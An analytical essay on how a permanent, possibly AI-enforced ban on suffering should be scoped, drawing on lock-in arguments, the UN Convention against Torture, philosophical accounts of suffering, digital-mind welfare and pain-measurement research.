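# What a permanent ban on suffering should cover: extreme or all suffering, deliberate or foreseen

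## What a permanent ban is and what its scope must settle

A permanent ban is a rule against some conduct that its makers intend never to be repealed or weakened. Lawmakers have long wanted such rules but could not make them last, because each generation can undo the laws of the one before. Advanced artificial intelligence may make it possible to keep them in force. If it does, people will have to choose which rules should be permanent, and a common suggestion is a ban on causing suffering, or at least on torture.

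Agreeing to ban suffering permanently leaves open the ban's scope, meaning the states, acts and omissions it covers. The ban might forbid only cruelty, or it might be broad enough to forbid painful dentistry. A legislature can amend an ordinary law if its scope proves wrong, but the makers of a permanent ban could not, so they would have to get the scope roughly right the first time.

### How a rule could last indefinitely

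Rules change partly because people die and their successors want other things. New technologies and outside rivals also displace whoever is in charge. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that these sources of change could disappear within decades of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The core of his argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

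Suppose that one country or coalition dominates the world and wants to keep some constitution forever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It gives the AGI the power to do so, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to defer to the AGI in disputed cases. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Because deployed AI systems may change as they keep learning, it reloads the original from time to time to check on them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

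Unlike a written constitution, which outlasts the people who could have explained it, a preserved AGI could keep judging new cases in the same way. Digital error correction, which adds redundant information to a file so that a computer can detect and repair damage, could keep the copy exact for millions of years. If individual systems drift at random, the institution could ask many of them the same question and follow the majority. These methods would also preserve any mistakes in the original.

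The scheme doesn't strictly need a world government either. Two countries could bind themselves by a treaty that their own AI systems enforce, provided each could verify how the other had built its systems. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such an agreement could persist even if both parties came to regret it.

The result is usually called lock-in, a state in which some value or institution can no longer change, or can change only with great difficulty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of society locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. MacAskill finds the word awkward because the people in power may remain able to change course and never do so. A ban could last in this way if a society designed its successors, biological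 or digital, to abhor torture, since the ban would then need no enforcement.

There are serious doubts about all this. Nobody yet knows how to align an AGI reliably with a constitution. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to other steps in the argument. He observes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal yet change their values a great deal, and that software never dies but "consistently rots". Being immortal also wouldn't give anyone control of the world, since it is easy to imagine immortals who compete. Hanson estimates that even a power that controlled the Earth would meet alien rivals in roughly a billion years.

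The objection about unstable values is weaker against a scheme that keeps returning to an archived original, since that scheme does not rely on the working systems staying the same. It still has some force, because software fails largely when the world around it changes, and an archived judge would have the same problem with any case its makers had never imagined. The objection about takeover seems stronger. Indefinite enforcement needs either a dominant power or a treaty that no party can escape, and MacAskill offers only reasons to expect one, chiefly that a small lead in AI could quickly become a decisive advantage. Even if aliens ended the rule after a billion years, it would still be worth wording carefully.

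A ban might also become permanent without anyone planning it. A government that can secure its position for ten years may use that time to secure twenty more, and then forty, a process that Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". MacAskill adds that the world might first commit only to some minimal moral norms and then slide into a much more thorough lock-in. The first wording could also be written in a hurry. *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Spain and Portugal finished dividing the Americas between them within fifteen months of Columbus's return, with no maps and no agreement that he had found a new continent.

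### Why a ban on torture is a common candidate

People who disagree about what a good future looks like may still agree on some futures to rule out, and the same forum post proposes building a shared moral floor from such agreements. Its examples include immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering, though its author concedes that the agreement may be less universal than it looks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) offers a practical argument, suggesting that avoiding the worst cases may be easier than bringing about a utopia.

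The technology that makes lock-in possible also increases the potential for suffering. MacAskill thinks someone who becomes a global dictator is more likely than most people to be a sadist and might torture enemies for entertainment. If digital minds, which run on computer hardware, can have experiences, anyone with enough hardware could create victims in private and copy them at will.

A permanent ban on torture could also build on existing law. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984) already treats the ban as absolute. Under Article 2, no "exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and public emergency, can justify torture. Few other rules come so close to the form a permanent prohibition would need.

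### Constraints and goals

A rule against suffering can be a constraint or a goal for an agent. A constraint limits what the agent may do, whatever else it is trying to achieve. A goal is something the agent must promote. Suppose an agent can save five people from torture only by torturing a sixth. It would refuse if it had a constraint against torturing, but go ahead if its goal were to minimize torture.

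A constraint against causing suffering is also less demanding than a goal of reducing it. An agent can usually keep to the constraint by doing nothing, which leaves its time and resources free for other things. The goal is never finished, because there is always more suffering to look for.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how states might bind their AI agents, gives an example of a constraint in machine form. Its proposed agents would loyally carry out their state's instructions but refuse any action that breaches a designated treaty. The state sets the agent's aims, and the treaty mostly limits what the agent may do to pursue them. Expert commentary that the University of Oxford (2026) published on the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, favors a similar approach. It suggests that human rights protections built into the AI system would be a stronger guarantee than contractual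 limits negotiated between a government and a company, which are hard to monitor in areas such as national security.

MacAskill's constitutional AGI, by contrast, has enforcement as its goal and would watch for violations and stop them. So the same ban can be a constraint on everyone and a goal for the enforcer. Even then, preventing violations is a much narrower goal than preventing suffering, since a painful disease, for example, causes suffering without breaking a rule against torture. Article 2 of the United Nations convention also combines a constraint with a goal, because it forbids states to justify torture and requires every state to take effective measures to prevent it in territory under its jurisdiction.

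The distinction between a constraint and a goal becomes less clear once a ban covers omissions. An agent then also breaks the ban by failing to prevent suffering, so it can no longer comply by doing nothing, and the ban starts to require action as a goal would.

### The definition of torture in Article 1

Article 1 of the United Nations convention against torture shows what settling a ban's scope involves. CTI's *UN Convention against Torture*, an explainer for governments considering ratification, lists four elements in the article's definition of torture: severity, intention, purpose and official involvement. The definition's last sentence excludes suffering that results only from lawful sanctions.

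The pain or suffering must be "severe", and it may be physical or mental. This sets the threshold, which is how bad suffering has to be before the ban applies. Article 1 contains no scale, list of injuries or minimum duration, so whoever applies it has to judge what counts as severe. Ill-treatment that falls short of torture comes under weaker duties elsewhere in the Convention.

Somebody must also inflict the suffering intentionally. Suffering is intended when it is the agent's goal or a means to it, as when someone hurts a child to frighten the parents. It is foreseen when the agent expects it as a side effect of an act, and allowed when the agent could have prevented it and did not. On its face, "intentionally" covers only intended suffering, although courts have had to decide how much foresight amounts to intention.

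The element of purpose concerns the agent's reasons. Article 1 lists obtaining information or a confession, punishment, intimidation, coercion, and any reason based on discrimination. The phrase "for such purposes as" leaves the list open to similar purposes, but the list does not include amusement. Someone who thinks torture is wrong because of what the victim goes through will see little point in the list, and might drop the purpose element from a permanent ban.

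Article 1 applies only if a public official, or someone acting in an official capacity, inflicts the suffering, instigates it, or gives "consent or acquiescence" to it. A kidnapper who acts alone therefore falls outside Article 1 and is left to ordinary criminal law. That limit is sensible for a treaty among states, but it would leave a large gap in a ban meant to cover private owners of digital minds. The word "acquiescence" also covers some suffering that officials merely allow. An official who knowingly lets a torturer work can meet this requirement by doing nothing, though someone must still be inflicting the pain on purpose.

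The exclusion exempts pain "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions" that would otherwise count under the definition. Over a long enough time, this may be the most vulnerable part of the definition. If "lawful" means whatever the law of the day permits, later lawmakers could shrink the ban by creating new punishments, without changing its wording.

Article 1 also requires the victim to be "a person", which excludes animals and leaves open whether digital minds are covered. It allows other treaties and national laws to cover more, so its definition is a minimum. A permanent ban could also set a minimum, with a core that nobody may weaken but later generations may add to.

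### Six scopes

The severity of the suffering and the agent's link to it affect how much a ban covers more than the other terms do. Drafters can make smaller adjustments by changing who is bound, for what reasons and with what exemptions. The ban may cover all suffering or only extreme suffering, meaning suffering as intense as torture. It may cover only intended suffering, both intended and foreseen suffering, or intended, foreseen and allowed suffering. Together these choices give six possible scopes.

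| | Intended only | Foreseen as well | Allowed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extreme suffering** | No agent may aim at agony, as an end or as a means. | Nor may an agent do what it expects to cause agony as a side effect. | Nor may an agent leave agony in place that it could prevent. |
| **All suffering** | No agent may aim at any suffering, however mild. | Nor may an agent do what it expects to cause any suffering as a side effect. | Nor may an agent leave any suffering in place that it could prevent. |

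Each scope contains everything to its left, and each scope in the lower row contains the one above it, but the six do not form a single order from narrow to wide. A pinch meant to hurt breaks a ban on all intended suffering but not a ban on extreme suffering, even one that covers side effects and omissions. An agony that nobody caused and somebody could have relieved breaks a ban on extreme suffering that covers omissions, but not a ban on all intended suffering. So two people can each rightly object that the other's ban is too weak. Article 1 belongs in the top left cell but is narrower than that cell, because it requires a purpose and official involvement.

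### Probability and the creation of new beings

The grid describes suffering as if agents knew what would follow from their acts, but mostly they know only the probabilities. Almost any large undertaking, such as building a road or testing a drug, carries some risk that someone will end up in agony. A ban limited to suffering that was certain to occur would prohibit very little, while one that applied to any chance of suffering would prohibit nearly everything. Anyone drafting a ban must therefore decide how probable the suffering must be, or find some other way to treat risk. Article 3 of the United Nations convention forbids a state to send anyone to a country where there are "substantial grounds for believing" that the person would be in danger of torture. That standard requires only danger, well short of certainty, and sets no numerical threshold.

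The grid also doesn't settle how a ban applies to beings who do not exist yet. Parents, animal breeders and the makers of digital minds create lives, along with whatever pain those lives contain. Does creating a being count as causing the pain it later feels? If so, can the good things in its life make creating it permissible? The question is hardest for net-positive lives, whose goods outweigh their bads for the one who lives them. Someone might accept any of the six scopes and still not know whether it permits creating such a life.

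### Five cases

Five cases put these questions in concrete form.

- An interrogator inflicts agony on a prisoner in order to get information.
- A government runs a squalid prison. Its officials know that the conditions cause agony among the inmates, and nobody aims at that agony.
- The staff of a burn ward give patients a treatment that hurts badly and heals them.
- A forest fire is burning animals alive, and people who could put it out are in reach of it.
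- A group founds a settlement that creates a billion good lives. One in a thousand of those lives includes an hour of unbearable pain. That comes to a million lives and a million hours, or about 114 years of such pain if the hours ran end to end.

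## What counts as suffering: bad feeling or frustrated preference

People agree that the interrogator's prisoner and the patients on the burn ward suffer. A permanent ban would also have to address disputed cases, such as an AI system that pursues goals and may feel nothing when it fails. Whether the ban protects that system depends on what "suffering" means. The definitions philosophers have proposed almost always agree about ordinary pains such as toothaches, but they differ about minds that somebody has damaged or designed.

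### Four accounts of suffering

On the felt-quality account, suffering is any experience with a particular felt badness that the subject notices directly. On this view, nausea, burns and loneliness share this feel but differ in other ways. However, Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that people who look inward find no single feeling common to all their pleasures, and he sees the same problem for pains. Brain research doesn't give the account much support either. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026) cites evidence that most of the brain's responses to how pleasant a taste is have no counterpart in its responses to how pleasant a sight is. This doesn't refute the account, since different brain activity could still produce the same feeling, but drafters shouldn't count on finding a single brain marker of suffering.

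Heathwood prefers the dislike account, which explains unpleasantness by what the subject wants. He develops it for pleasure and holds that pain mirrors pleasure. On this account, a sensation is unpleasant at a given moment if and only if the person having it wants it, at that moment, not to be happening, and wants this for its own sake. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want the sting, but only as a sign that the alcohol is working, so it is still painful. The definition specifies the moment because tastes change. An adult may long for a sugary childhood cereal and then find it awful at the first spoonful. Heathwood also quotes Derek Parfit's view that a pain is worse the more the person feeling it wants to be without it, which gives the account a measure of severity.

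*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) draws on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas and identifies suffering with craving, a conscious need to change something about one's present experience. On this view, a moment is perfect for the person living through it if and only if it contains no craving, so intense pleasure is no better, as an experience, than quiet contentment. Gloor distinguishes cravings from considered desires, such as wanting a university degree, which people can have without feeling an urge. Tight shoes, thirst and boredom all involve cravings, so a ban on all suffering in this sense would affect nearly every waking hour.

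One objection to tranquilism is that a severely depressed person may feel terrible yet want nothing. Gloor replies that such a person lacks motivation but still feels an urgent need to feel different, since otherwise nobody would call the state bad. This reply comes close to making tranquilism true by definition.

On the preference account, a being suffers when something it wants doesn't happen, whether or not it knows or feels anything about it. A being keeps these preferences during dreamless sleep. Some versions count only the being's wants about its own life, or only what it would want if well informed. Calling an unfelt failure "suffering" stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, but a ban could be worded to cover it.

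### Pain that does not bother the patient

Pain and suffering are different. Kauppinen (2019) points out in *The World According to Suffering* that stepping on a Lego brick hurts without amounting to suffering, while exhaustion and anxiety can be suffering without being painful. The difference seems sharper in pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage that Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described in 1928. Patients smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and often offer another part of the body to be pricked.

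*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reviews case reports of pain asymbolia. One patient said of a painful stimulus, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who met strict criteria, and measured how three of them responded to increasing stimulation. These three first called the stimulus painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The gap between the levels they called painful and intolerable was over 600 percent larger than in the healthy group.

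The usual interpretation is that these patients feel pain without the part that makes it unpleasant. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain 2014) contrasts this with Colin Klein's view that the pains are normal and the patients have lost the capacity to respond to them. Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients feel pain at all, because two patients in a 1948 report repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, and many others had language disorders that may have stopped them from understanding the question. In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) consider these reasons relatively weak and think the dispute depends on how the condition is classified.

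The evidence from asymbolia is thin. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about thirty reported cases, and many of the reports are old. But other evidence also supports the distinction between a sensation and its unpleasantness. Patients on morphine often report that their pain is still there but no longer troubles them, and Soland's *Pain Intensities* cites an experiment in which hypnotic suggestion changed how bad a pain felt without changing its sensory intensity.

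A ban on "pain" would be a poor substitute for a ban on suffering. It would miss despair, and judges would disagree about whether patients with asymbolia, who report pain but don't find it unpleasant, are in pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain's 1979 definition, which Aydede (2017) supports in *Defending the IASP Definition of Pain*, makes unpleasantness part of pain. Judges who followed it would say that these patients are not in pain, despite their reports.

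### Where the accounts disagree

The philosopher Michael Brady has proposed a combined test, under which a person suffers when she has an unpleasant experience and actively wants it not to be happening. The table compares this test with the other four accounts on cases chosen to show where they differ.

| Would a ban cover it? | Felt quality | Dislike | Tranquilism | Preference | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
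| An agent with strong, thwarted goals and no feelings | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A being built to want its agony for its own sake | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A being built to accept its agony for the sake of a cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it also wants the agony to end |
| A contented slave | No | No | No | Only if informed wants count | No |
| A dead person's broken wish | No | No | No | Yes | No |
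| Grief the mourner would not give up | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Only if she also wants it to end |

An agent with desires but no feelings may already exist, and only a ban that covers frustrated preferences would protect it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some AI systems have wellbeing even if they lack consciousness, because on several leading theories it is enough to have desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that those theories need consciousness too.

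A being could be engineered to want its own agony in two ways. Its makers might make it want the sensation for its own sake, in which case Heathwood would deny that the sensation is unpleasant. He discusses a researcher who comes to want dizziness for its own sake, and he thinks it is a mistake to deny that this dizziness could be pleasant. His mother would make the same mistake if she argued that the sensations he enjoys in a hot curry can't be pleasures because she found similar ones painful. Or the makers might convince the being that its agony serves a noble end. It would then still dislike the sensation and crave relief, but prefer on balance to go on. Ordinary masochists may be more like this second being, since *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes their aversion to the pain as still present but largely overridden by a desire for what the pain brings.

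An inspector would find it hard to tell these two beings apart, because both would say they wanted to continue. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) recommend against creating any mind that is likely to be miserable, even one that would approve of its own creation. Their reason is the danger of "engineered consent to misery".

The contented slave has come to want only what his master allows. He feels no distress, and his actual wants are satisfied. A preference account can count him as suffering only if it includes what he would want if he had known freedom. Accounts based on feelings or actual wants imply that he isn't suffering. That may be right, because slavery is wrong for reasons besides suffering, but it means that a ban on suffering can't also serve as a ban on slavery. The gap could be large in practice. Bostrom and Shulman warn that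 one unusually compliant digital mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if there were a market for its labor.

A person's wishes can be frustrated after she dies, as when a friend publishes the drafts a novelist asked him to burn. A permanent ban that counted this as suffering would become more restrictive over time, because each generation would leave behind more wishes to respect. Limiting the ban to the preferences of living beings would prevent that, but anyone who thinks frustration matters even when nobody feels it would need a reason for the limit.

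In the last case, from Kauppinen, a mother whose child has died in an accident wants the child back but doesn't want her grief to stop, because she thinks grief is the right response. By Heathwood's reasoning, she may still dislike the feeling for its own sake while having another reason to want it, like the person with the cut who wants the sting. Tranquilism probably covers her too if she longs to be holding the child. The preference account also covers her because her wish that the child had lived is frustrated, but that wish would be just as frustrated if she felt nothing.

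### The case for banning bad feeling

A hedonic ban, which defines suffering as bad feeling, covers what seems most terrible about torture, which is how it feels. Knutsson and Vinding, who write on ethical views that prioritize reducing suffering, say one reason to prevent severe suffering is simply that the victim feels horrible. If an interrogator tried to torture a prisoner without knowing that the prisoner was fully anesthetized, he would certainly do wrong and might maim the prisoner, but the prisoner would feel no agony. A frustrated preference that the person doesn't feel also lacks whatever makes agony terrible, so a ban aimed at agony has no reason to cover it.

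Bain adds that the unpleasantness of pain is bad in itself, and that accounts based on desire can't explain this. People want a burn to stop because it feels bad, so it would be strange if, as these accounts hold, it felt bad only because they wanted it to stop. Heathwood would answer that the sensations people call bad have nothing in common except that people want them to stop.

A hedonic ban also does not cover many everyday setbacks. An author whose book goes out of print without her knowing has a frustrated preference but no bad feeling. If she did find out, a hedonic ban on all suffering would have to cover her disappointment.

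The most serious objection to defining suffering as bad feeling is that feelings may be impossible to verify, especially in digital minds. Someone accused of torturing a digital mind could deny that it felt anything. The best reply is that a ban can target feelings and still use preferences as evidence of them. Researchers are already trying this. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares a model's stated preferences with its behavior, assuming that satisfying preferences is closely tied to welfare. *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 paper with the same title as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, measures "functional wellbeing" without claiming that models are conscious. It finds that models treat some experiences as good and others as bad, and try to end the bad ones when they can.

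Evidence of this kind would help most against careless owners. It would be much weaker against an owner who had trained a mind to hide its aversions or welcome its treatment, and an owner who wanted victims would have a strong reason to do that.

### The case for banning what a being rejects

The main attraction of a preference-based ban is that it could forbid treatment that a system consistently resists, even if no one yet knows whether the system is conscious. It would also respect the victim's own judgment. Knutsson and Vinding argue that severe suffering should be prevented both because of how it feels and because the victim rejects it, or at least has not consented to it.

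The obvious objection to a ban on frustrating preferences is that nobody could obey it. When two people want the same job, at least one of them won't get what they want. A defender can narrow the ban to strong preferences about what others do to one's own body or mind. It would then no longer cover the losing applicant, but it would still cover a system that resists being run through the same ordeal a million times. This change is reasonable and keeps most of the idea's appeal.

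Engineered preferences are harder to deal with. A defender of the preference view might disregard wants that someone installed in a being to exploit it. But every digital mind gets its initial wants from its makers or their training methods, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing AI systems to have specific motivations is not generally wrong. The ban would therefore need to separate harmless design from abuse. The most natural test is whether the design makes a being accept a state that feels terrible, which again depends on feelings.

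Frustrated preferences therefore seem to work better as evidence of suffering than as the thing a ban forbids. The main drawback is that a ban on bad feeling alone would not protect beings that have wants but no feelings, if anything can go badly for them. Someone who finds Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini persuasive might add a separate, weaker protection for such beings, since calling their frustration suffering would put a thwarted chess program under the same rule as a torture victim.

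### Requiring both

Brady's combined test avoids several of these problems. It excludes unfelt frustrations, the asymbolic patient's pinpricks, and minor aches that don't bother the person who has them. It also matches how people usually recognize suffering, as something that feels bad and that the sufferer wants to end.

The grieving mother is a problem for Brady's theory because she seems not to want her grief to end. Brady could say that she does want it to end but also has a higher-order desire for it to continue. Kauppinen replies that the only reason to say she wants it to end is to save the theory. He suggests that the desire should be about the sufferer's whole situation. On his account, to suffer is, roughly, to see one's situation as calling for change, want that change and believe one can't bring it about. This covers both toothache and grief, but it still excludes a being that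 wanted its agony for its own sake.

Requiring a wish about one's own experience may also exclude some of the most vulnerable victims. Brady accepts that his account raises the question of whether young children and animals can have such a wish. A newborn that can want warmth can presumably want a pain to stop, so the requirement may be less demanding than it sounds. Knutsson and Vinding also mention people in such distress that they can no longer judge or consent to anything. If the distress also drove out any definite wish for relief, the requirement would exclude them when their suffering was at its worst.

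In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Brady's *Suffering and Virtue* welcomes the idea that removing either a sensation or the desire to be rid of it can bring relief. That is good news for patients with chronic pain, but under a permanent ban it would let a torturer comply by altering the victim's desires while leaving the sensation unchanged. It is unclear whether the sensation and the desire can be separated in animals. *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that drugs can reduce people's wanting for cocaine without reducing their pleasure in it, but that the urge to escape physical pain may be inseparable from its unpleasantness. If the two are inseparable in animals, a definition of suffering that requires both would exclude few animals that suffer. But the makers of digital minds might be able to separate them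 deliberately, so a permanent ban would do better to treat a wish for relief as strong evidence of suffering than as a requirement.

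## Defining and measuring torture-level suffering

A ban on extreme suffering needs a threshold. The United Nations Convention against Torture uses the word "severe" but doesn't define it, so judges have to set the threshold themselves. Drafters could define it by how intense the suffering feels, whether the victim can bear it, how it affects the victim's behavior and thought, or how closely it resembles examples on a list. The suffering of a person on fire would meet all four tests, but suffering from a mock execution or a kidney stone, or that of an injured fish, might meet only some of them.

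### Four ways to set the threshold

Felt intensity is the most direct test of torture-level suffering, because torture differs from a headache mainly in how bad it feels. But nobody can observe another person's feelings, and feelings have no natural unit. Under a ban on "pain above a certain intensity", each judge would have to guess whether the pain had passed the limit.

Unbearability depends on the victim's own attitude. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) defines unbearable suffering as suffering so intense that the sufferer is unable to consent to it. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Tomasik, 2015) suggests asking whether the person would agree, at that moment, to go on suffering in return for something she values later. If at any point she would press a "Stop" button, the suffering has become unbearable. The threshold is then the point where her attitude changes,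 and no outsider has to choose a number. Vinding adds that some suffering can be clearly bearable and some clearly unbearable even if the change from one to the other is gradual.

Tomasik notes that this test might count even a pinprick as unbearable, since someone who gains nothing from it has no reason to agree to it. It would be better to ask what the person would give up to make the pain stop. Someone in agony might sacrifice everything, but hardly anyone would sacrifice their future to avoid a pinprick. Even this version fails for a martyr who won't give up her faith to stop the pain of being burned, because any sensible ban on torture would forbid burning her.

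People also change their minds. Someone might calmly accept an hour of torture for a large reward and then, during the hour, want to hand the reward back. Tomasik sides with the judgment made during the torture, partly because people forget how bad their past suffering was. People in agony may be unable to judge such a trade properly, as critics could say, but a threshold only has to identify agony, and being unable to care about anything except relief is good evidence of it.

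Effects on behavior and thought help in measuring suffering because other people can see them. For example, fresh severe burns stop a person from doing arithmetic that they could still do with a mild headache. But victims differ in what they show, and some can't show anything.

A list of causes, such as burning, suffocation and electric shocks, is the easiest test to apply, but the same cause can produce very different feelings. Vinding observes that touching an object at 200 degrees Celsius for a split second may cause no suffering at all, while a long burn at 100 degrees can be far worse. A permanent list would also miss methods not yet invented. Drafters could add "and anything as bad as these", but judges would then need a way to compare new cases with the listed ones.

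A ban could combine the tests by defining extreme suffering as suffering that a victim would give up almost anything to end, and by counting the listed examples as extreme without further proof, which would protect the martyr. In other cases, it could accept effects on behavior and thought as evidence.

### The Welfare Footprint categories

The most developed test based on effects comes from Welfare Footprint, a project that estimates how much time farm animals spend in pain. The project uses "Pain" to mean any state that feels bad, including fear and boredom. Its *Pain Intensity Categories* distinguishes four levels.

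| | Annoying | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the sufferer ignore it?** | Most of the time | For a while, with distraction | Very briefly | No |
| **Ordinary activity** | Normal | Reduced | Badly disrupted, with little or no enjoyment | Impossible |
| **Price the sufferer would pay for relief** | Minimal | Moderate, without taking extra risks | Important resources and safety | Anything, including life |
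| **What relieves it** | Drugs have no expected effect | Usual drugs and doses | Stronger drugs or higher doses | Possibly only anesthesia or unconsciousness |

Excruciating pain is pain that individuals don't normally tolerate even for a few seconds. Many people would choose to die rather than endure it. The project's examples are scalding and severe burning. Sufferers may scream, shake, tense their muscles or become extremely restless. They may also do things they would otherwise do almost anything to avoid, such as running into the open where predators can catch them. They can't conceal the pain, and they have almost no attention left for anything else.

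Not everything people call torture probably reaches this level. Prisoners can endure isolation or forced standing for far longer than a few seconds, however terrible it becomes. A ban that began at Excruciating might therefore permit some well-known methods of torture. A ban that began at Disabling would cover most of them, but Welfare Footprint also puts the pain of a bone fracture at the moment of the break in that category. If that ban also covered foreseen suffering, it could forbid any sport in which players regularly break bones.

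Some of the criteria also measure more than intensity. Cluster headache, which causes attacks of extreme pain on one side of the head, drives 55 percent of patients to consider suicide, according to the clinical guideline *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*. But attacks last from fifteen minutes to three hours and can come eight times a day, and suicidal thoughts become more common the longer a patient has had the disease. Some patients may want to die because they dread years of further attacks, so the suicide criterion partly reflects duration and lost hope. The rule that nobody can conceal excruciating pain also has an exception, since a torturer could give a conscious victim a paralyzing drug that prevents them from showing pain.

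### Why a 0 to 10 scale is weak at the top

Doctors often ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain possible. In *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions*, Burish and colleagues (2021) asked 1,604 people with cluster headache to rate their attacks on this scale, and the average rating was 9.7. On average, respondents who had experienced other painful conditions rated labor 7.2, pancreatitis 7.0 and kidney stones 6.9.

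Of the 1,604 respondents, 72 percent gave a cluster headache the maximum score of 10. If one of these people later had an attack twice as bad, the score couldn't rise. This ceiling effect probably also helps explain why scores varied much less for cluster headache than for labor.

The comparison between conditions is more informative than the scores themselves, because each respondent was comparing pains she had felt herself. Most relied on memory, but *Cluster Headache vs. Labor* describes a patient whose attacks began again five days after she gave birth. She had refused an epidural in order to compare the two, and said she would rather give birth sixteen times in a day than have one cluster headache. However, people who have had cluster headaches may rate labor lower because of them. A woman who has never had one might give the same labor a 10, and a ban that started at 9 would then cover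 her labor pain but not theirs.

Physical signs don't reliably show who is in maximal pain. In the survey, 91 percent of patients who reported maximal pain had red or watering eyes during attacks, but so did 85 percent of those who reported less pain.

Another difficulty is that the distance between 9 and 10 on a pain scale may be much greater than the distance between 2 and 3. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) proposes that the most intense pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. Its 2019 online pilot survey included 97 adults, after excluding thirteen likely bots. Respondents described the worst pains they remembered and scored them from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. They then said how many times worse the worst pain had been than the second worst. They answered the same questions about pleasure.

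The median answer was that the worst pain had been twice as bad. If the scale is even, scores of 10 and 8 imply that the worst pain was only 1.25 times as bad. Among the 65 people whose answers about pain allowed a clean comparison, 86 percent gave a larger ratio than their scores implied. The paper suggests that the scale has a "kink", meaning that people use it fairly evenly up to about 8 and then fit everything worse into the remaining space.

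The survey gives good reason to doubt that the top of the scale is evenly spaced, but it is weak evidence for a hundredfold range. Reaching a factor of 100 would take between six and seven doublings, and nobody asked respondents whether such steps existed further down the scale. "Twice as bad" may also just mean "much worse". People forget unpleasant events or reshape their memories to fit later stories, and someone who clearly remembers the worst pain of their life may pick the second worst almost at random. The Qualia Research Institute, where the hypothesis originated, also paid for the survey.

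Some specialists treat pain scales as logarithmic. *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) cites the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insects sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4. Schmidt said each number was like ten of the one before, so ten honeybee stings equal one harvester ant sting. This is one man's impression, and ten stings are not obviously the same as one sting that feels ten times as intense.

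Applying a ban requires knowing whether a pain is above the threshold, but not how far above, so an uneven pain scale does no harm if the threshold is well below the top of the scale. The unevenness matters more if the ban covers only the very worst suffering, because pains that score 10 may differ enormously in intensity.

### What survivors of torture reported

Lists of torture methods tend to emphasize physical pain. Başoğlu, Livanou and Crnobarić (2007), in *Torture vs Other Cruel, Inhuman, and Degrading Treatment*, tested whether that emphasis is justified. Between 2000 and 2002, psychiatrists and psychologists interviewed 279 torture survivors from Sarajevo, Banja Luka, Rijeka and Belgrade, on average eight years after the survivors were last tortured. The interviewers asked about 46 kinds of ill-treatment, and survivors rated the distress each had caused them from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).

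| Treatment | Average distress |
|---|---|
| Rape | 3.9 |
| Suffocation | 3.8 |
| Electric shocks | 3.7 |
| Sham execution | 3.7 |
| Seeing the torture of someone close | 3.6 |
| Beating | 3.5 |
| Isolation | 3.5 |
| Sleep deprivation | 3.1 |
| Forced standing | 3.0 |
| Food deprivation | 2.7 |

The averages for physical torture ran from 3.2 to 3.8, and nearly half of the other treatments fell within the same range. Başoğlu and colleagues conclude that physical torture is not distinct from other ill-treatment in the suffering it causes, and that the convention's distinction between torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment lacks support.

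The first conclusion is a good reason not to define torture by physical pain. A ban limited to physical pain would exempt sham executions, which survivors found as distressing as electric shocks. The second conclusion seems too strong. Deprivation of basic needs averaged 2.8 as a group, compared with 3.4 for physical torture, so the ratings do show some difference in severity. The difference might have been larger on a scale with more levels at the top, since "extremely distressing" could cover both a beating and something far worse. Survivors had also usually endured many treatments together, so a rating for one treatment can include the effect of another. Being blindfolded, for example, is more frightening when a beating may follow.

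### What after-effects show

Başoğlu and colleagues also answered a US Justice Department memorandum that argued that severe mental suffering requires proof of "prolonged mental harm", such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Their evidence against that requirement is strong. In an earlier study of political activists who had endured an average of 23 forms of torture, 67 percent never developed PTSD. The memorandum's test would therefore benefit a torturer who chose a resilient victim.

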